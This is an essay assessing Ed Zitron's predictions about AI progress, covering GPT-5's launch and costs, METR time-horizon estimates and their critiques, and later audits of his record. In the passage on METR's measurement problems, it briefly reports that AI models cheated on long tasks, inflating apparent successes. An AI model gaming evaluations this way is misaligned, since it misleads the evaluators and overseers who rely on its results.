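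A second invented example shows why the total could go either way. If a quick answer costs one unit and a reasoning answer costs ten, and reasoning answers rise from 1% to 7% of all answers, the average cost rises by about half, from 1.09 units to 1.63. But OpenAI reported that GPT-5 did better than o3 in its tests while writing 50% to 80% fewer tokens. If reasoning answers became 50% cheaper, the average would be 1.28 units, still above the original 1.09, and if they became 80% cheaper it would fall slightly below that, to 1.07.

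Zitron's two newsletters are in some tension. On 8 August he said OpenAI had made ChatGPT worse to save money, and about a week later he said the new version cost more to run. He reconciles the two claims by supposing that OpenAI tried to save money and failed, which is possible. But users would be worse off only if the extra spending was wasted. If it paid for reasoning that free users had never had before, they were getting more from ChatGPT, and the charge of enshittification is much weaker.

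### What OpenAI did next

On 11 December 2025, OpenAI stopped ChatGPT from automatically switching Free and Go users to the reasoning model. They would get the fast model unless they asked for reasoning. OpenAI said in its release notes that the change was "to maximize choice", although it removed an option. If automatic switching had been saving money on these users, OpenAI would have had little reason to remove it, so cost is a plausible motive. Speed may have mattered too. A month later, OpenAI shortened its models' reasoning times because users preferred faster answers.

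Paying users kept automatic switching for longer. In March 2026, OpenAI moved the "Auto" option into a settings menu, though the fast version of GPT-5.5 could still switch to reasoning on its own, according to OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 in ChatGPT*. AI Toolbox, which sells a ChatGPT browser extension, says automatic switching ended on the Plus and Pro plans on 14 September 2026. By November, OpenAI was telling those subscribers on its help pages to choose how much the model should think, while business customers could still let ChatGPT decide.

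OpenAI had said at launch that it planned to combine the fast and reasoning models into one. By late 2026 it had largely done so for paying users, with one model, GPT-6 Sol, handling everything from instant answers to long reasoning. This also avoids much of the caching loss. OpenAI tells developers how to change the amount of reasoning during a conversation without losing the saved text. It warns that changing the main setting directly can rewrite the hidden instructions at the start of the prompt and so make the saved text useless. Zitron was right that switching modes could be wasteful, but OpenAI found a way to avoid much of the waste.

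Zitron was wrong about the API. He wrote that the launch "feels like OpenAI is walking away from its API entirely", mainly because the announcement hardly mentioned developers. But the announcement linked to a separate page for developers, and the system card listed three versions of GPT-5 that they could use. His monologue also cited Altman's plan to put paying ChatGPT users ahead of new API demand, but that plan was meant to last only a couple of months. OpenAI left the API unchanged when it retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026, and by November it was selling developers access to GPT-6.2.

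## Was GPT-5 a sign of stalling, and what did later models show?

GPT-5 was a modest step up from o3, which OpenAI had released less than four months earlier, and a much larger one from GPT-4.5. METR estimates the length of task, in skilled human working time, that a model can complete half the time. That estimate rose from about 30 minutes for an early GPT-4.5 to 2 hours 17 minutes for GPT-5. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025), a thread on the forum LessWrong, compared GPT-5's result with METR's figures for o3 (1 hour 32 minutes) and for xAI's Grok 4, the previous record holder (1 hour 50 minutes). At an 80% success rate, GPT-5's task length was only 25 minutes, compared with a previous best of 20 minutes.

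METR calls this measure a time horizon and explains it in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. METR gives each model more than a hundred tasks, mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and times skilled people on most of them. It then fits a curve that predicts the model's chance of success from the time a person needs. The 50% horizon is the task length at which that chance is one half. Of the tasks that took people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

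### Was the step too small?

Cal Newport, writing in the *New Yorker*, and Gary Marcus saw GPT-5 as a sign that progress was stalling. Garrison Lovely, Timothy B. Lee and Zvi Mowshowitz, who all write about AI, replied that o1 and o3 had already delivered much of the gain. METR's figures support them. The time horizon it measures roughly tripled between GPT-4.5 and o3, then grew by about half between o3 and GPT-5. People who had been using o3 saw only the second increase. Most free users had never tried a reasoning model, so they got both increases at once.

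The second step was also close to the usual pace. Ryan Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, put the historical doubling time of METR's horizon at about 210 days. GPT-5 came out 113 days after o3, so a model exactly on that trend would have reached

$$92 \times 2^{113/210} \approx 134 \text{ minutes,}$$

which is three minutes short of GPT-5's actual score. At the faster pace Greenblatt measured for 2025, a doubling every 135 days, it would have reached about 164 minutes. One pair of models can't settle which trend was right, but neither comparison looks like a stall.

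GPT-5 was harder to reconcile with predictions of an explosive year. Greenblatt had seen reasonable arguments that models might reach eight hours by August, because companies were greatly expanding reinforcement learning. They did expand it, and several training runs were much bigger than GPT-4's, but he saw no very large jumps. That fits diminishing returns to training compute, in the sense that much bigger runs produced steady gains but no leap.

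GPT-5 is poor evidence of what another tenfold increase in training compute would achieve, because OpenAI doesn't seem to have made that increase. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the computing power behind AI models, judged that GPT-5 didn't use much more training compute than GPT-4.5. It should have used about ten times as much under the numbering that OpenAI's staff had described.

### What came after GPT-5

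The longest horizons METR measured grew quickly over the next six months. OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, both strong at coding, came out in November 2025, and Opus 4.6 followed in February. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives METR's estimates for the two Claude models.

| Model | METR published its estimate | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
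| o3 | April 2025 | 1 h 32 min |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 2 h 17 min |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | December 2025 | about 5 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours |

Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, doesn't take the last figure literally. METR had few tasks that long, and the estimate's 95% confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. Even the bottom of that range is more than twice GPT-5's horizon. In January, Cotra guessed that the best model would reach about 24 hours by the end of 2026, but by early March she thought that guess was much too low. When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in May, it warned that its tasks couldn't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours.

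Critics have found real problems with the measure. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 models and found that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks were almost equally hard for AI. Raising the time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. This makes some of the early progress look less impressive, but it makes progress in the disputed period look more impressive, because the time horizon rose from roughly 30 minutes to 5 hours between GPT-4.5 and Opus 4.5.

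METR's estimates of how long people take are uncertain too. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, calculated that a systematic error in those times could make every horizon 2.3 times too long or too short. Opus 4.6's estimated 12-hour horizon could then be anywhere from about 5 to 28 hours. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, because an error that affects all the models alike leaves the trend intact. Reviewers also threw out at least 16% of the apparent successes on tasks longer than eight hours because the models had cheated, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*.

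A bigger worry is that METR's tasks are tidier than most work. They have clear instructions and results that a computer can usually check, and reinforcement learning works best under those same conditions. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) reports METR's newer tests, some of which call for judgment. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) summarises an account of these tests in *MIT Technology Review*. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the designs useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

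Companies' records of their own AI use show a similar gap. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared these records with horizons that forecasters had extrapolated from general benchmark scores. At 80% success, the extrapolated horizon was 33 times the one Naam derived from OpenAI's internal data, and 41 times the one from Google's. This gap is a strong objection to using the METR trend to predict when AI will do months of unsupervised work. But OpenAI's internal horizon was also growing, though much more slowly than the forecasts, so the gap is only a weak objection to the claim that models improved.

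Recent mathematical proofs are evidence of progress that doesn't depend on timing anyone. In "The Mathocalypse" (October 2026), the computer scientist Scott Aaronson described an OpenAI release that included a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture. The conjecture implies that for many optimisation problems, even slightly beating the standard approximate methods is as hard as solving some of the hardest problems in computing. Lean, a proof-checking program, can verify the argument line by line. In November, AI helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis, the most famous open problem about prime numbers. These proofs go well beyond what models could do in July 2024, when Zitron wrote that he saw no signs that the transformer could do "significantly more than it currently does".

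### Where the gains came from

Jared Kaplan, the first author of the 2020 scaling-law paper, is now Anthropic's chief science officer. In "Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier" (December 2026), he wrote that most of the recent growth in capabilities had come from better algorithms. Anthropic used fewer than $10^{26}$ operations to train most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier. Public estimates of its training compute had usually been too high.

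Kaplan's account undermines the central premise of Zitron's 2024 forecast, that developers could improve a model only with more data or more compute. A scaling curve shows how much a model improves with extra compute when the training method stays roughly the same. Suppose researchers find a method that gets the same result with a tenth of the compute. A company that adopts it and uses as much compute as before will gain about as much as it would have gained from ten times the compute under the old method. Better methods can therefore keep improving models even if extra compute brings diminishing returns under each method.

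Zitron could be right that good text was running short and that ever-larger pretraining runs were a poor investment, and still be wrong about where the models would stop improving.

Kaplan still calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, and labs need a lot of it to test new methods. AI may also be speeding up the search for those methods. Newsroom America mentions a heavily redacted METR study suggesting that AI might be doubling the pace of AI progress at Anthropic.

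Many people besides Zitron underestimated AI progress. Benjamin Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of results. Superforecasters, who have excellent records at predicting world events, underestimated AI the most, along with the general public. AI experts and Todd himself also expected slower progress than occurred. But most of these people expected progress at some rate, while Zitron expected very little.

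### How Zitron's position changed

Later in August 2025, Zitron published *How To Argue With An AI Booster*, a 16,000-word guide to answering AI enthusiasts. If someone says AI is getting more powerful, he advises asking what "powerful" means, how the benchmarks relate to real work and which new products have resulted. An OpenAI model had just reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, and he suggests asking why the company hadn't released it and what practical uses it had made possible. These are good questions about usefulness, but a model can become far more capable before anyone finds a profitable use for it.

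Zitron is less careful about agents. He writes that they "don't work at all" and cites research from the software company Salesforce in which agents completed 58% of single-step tasks and 35% of longer ones. A 35% success rate is bad for most businesses, but it isn't zero, and it is weak evidence about the following year's models. He thinks agents won't replace programmers because "probabilistic models are a horrible means of taking precise actions". Coding agents got around much of that problem with the kind of test-and-retry loop that Luu had described in 2024.

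The guide also tells readers to make enthusiasts name a date for each prediction, "then call them on that date". Zitron himself had mostly stopped naming dates a year earlier, but he later predicted that the AI bubble would end "No later than Q2 2026", in an answer that Tsai reproduces from Dan Luu's review.

*Ed Zitron's AI prediction track record*, by Luu, quotes Zitron as saying in January 2026 that models were "basically the same as they were a year ago" and had "the same efficacy". This was his least defensible claim about capability in the whole period. The longest time horizon METR had measured by then was about 5 hours, compared with about 30 minutes for GPT-4.5, which had been released less than a year earlier. Luu reports that Zitron admitted to limited improvement in mid-2026.

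In *The AI Hater's Manifesto*, published on 25 August 2026, Zitron granted that language models "can do 'more' than they used to". He called them an interesting technology that could usefully speed up small units of work, as long as people didn't hand their work over to them entirely. In his own use, one took half an hour to help fix his son's *Minecraft* add-on, and another installed a mod but broke other things when he asked it to adjust the controller settings. He thought this a poor return on more than a trillion dollars of investment. Asked to imagine what the technology could do in a year, he answered "the same thing, I guess?"

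The concession matters because in 2024 he had predicted that the technology "won't do much more than it can do now". He now complained that the improvement was too small, too unreliable and too expensive. That claim is easier to defend, but a few experiments with *Minecraft* are weak evidence about what professional programmers can do with the same tools.

*Vanity Fair* also asked Zitron about his wrong predictions in an interview. *How Accurate Have Ed Zitron's Predictions Been?* (Heer, 2026) reports that he brushed the question off by saying he had learned a lot in two years. He told the magazine that without the "insane financialization", language models were probably "a $30 billion-a-year industry". A technology that had barely improved would be unlikely to support even an industry of that size.

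### The audits by Piper and Luu

Two writers checked Zitron's record in 2026. In the spring, Kelsey Piper of The Argument read several hundred thousand words of his recent work and compared his March 2024 essay on "peak AI" with one from 21 April 2026. She thought his early case was reasonable, because in 2024 many businesses admitted that they weren't really using AI, and AI companies were betting on large improvements that might not have come.

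Piper's main finding is that Zitron did not change his conclusion when AI improved. She says AI advanced much faster from 2024 to 2026 than in the previous two years, and that the price of GPT-4's level of ability fell to about a thousandth of its earlier level. Zitron had written in summer 2024 that generative AI "isn't getting much more efficient". In 2026 he relied more on accusations of fraud. For example, he bet that OpenAI was counting free tokens as revenue, while admitting he had no proof.

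Comparing two essays can show how an argument changed, but not how often its author was right. Piper does cite some support for Zitron's side, an Epoch AI analysis which found that OpenAI earned more from GPT-5 than the model cost to run, but not enough to recover its development costs before the next model replaced it. She thinks a sceptic could build a serious case on that analysis, but that Zitron can't because he rejects the figures behind it.

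Luu tried to score Zitron's individual predictions. He asked ChatGPT for a list, telling it not to favour right or wrong ones, then read or skimmed the posts it linked to. He removed untestable predictions and some that he thought ChatGPT had misread, most of which would have counted against Zitron. He concluded that Zitron was wrong about capability and about the two reasons he gave for his view, hallucinations and the shortage of data.

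A list made this way isn't a random sample. ChatGPT may have favoured Zitron's most discussed claims, and nobody knows what it missed, so the results don't give a reliable success rate. Luu also left out a correct forecast, that OpenAI would either collapse or raise a lot more money, because he considered it close to a tautology. He expected the review to contain errors. For one forecast, he switched from GPT-5 to GPT-4.5, which helps Zitron because GPT-4.5 was the more disappointing model.

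None of these flaws means the forecast that models would stop improving was right. Luu considers METR's measure of progress meaningless and points instead to his own work, including a new text search engine. It took minutes of his time, and he estimates that it would once have cost millions of dollars as part of a larger project.

### More code, but how much more software?

Zitron's better argument is that more capable models don't necessarily produce more of anything people value. He made it in 2024 with his white elephant comparison, and again in his guide to arguing with AI enthusiasts, which suggests asking whether software engineering "is entirely writing code". Software engineering involves more than writing code, and the data show a difference between the two.

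In 2026, the economists Mert Demirer, Leon Musolff and Liyuan Yang found that AI raised programmers' coding activity by as much as 180% but software releases by only 30%, as MIT Sloan reported in "AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?". If both figures applied to the same group, its programmers would be doing more than twice as much coding for each release. Somebody still has to decide what to build, review the code, test it and fix what breaks, and writing code faster doesn't speed up those steps by the same amount.

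Tests of whole jobs support the same conclusion. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tried six models on real tasks from Epoch AI's work, and none met the standard Epoch expects of an employee. This supports Zitron's refusal to hand work over completely, but not his guess that the next year's models would do "the same thing", because a model can fall short of an employee and still help employees more than its predecessor did.

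METR's pilot study *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) measured that kind of help directly. Researchers randomly assigned people either Opus 4.6 or Anthropic's newer Fable 5 and asked them to make a training program run faster. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what those with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight. The study used a single task with an easily measured result, the kind on which AI tends to do best.

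The 30% gain that Demirer, Musolff and Yang found is substantial for an industry as large as software, and it contradicts the idea that AI coding tools achieve nothing. But downloads didn't rise to match the extra releases. Some of the new software may be useful to a few people, or may save a company money without attracting any downloads. Much of it may be software hardly anyone wanted, and counting releases doesn't separate these cases.
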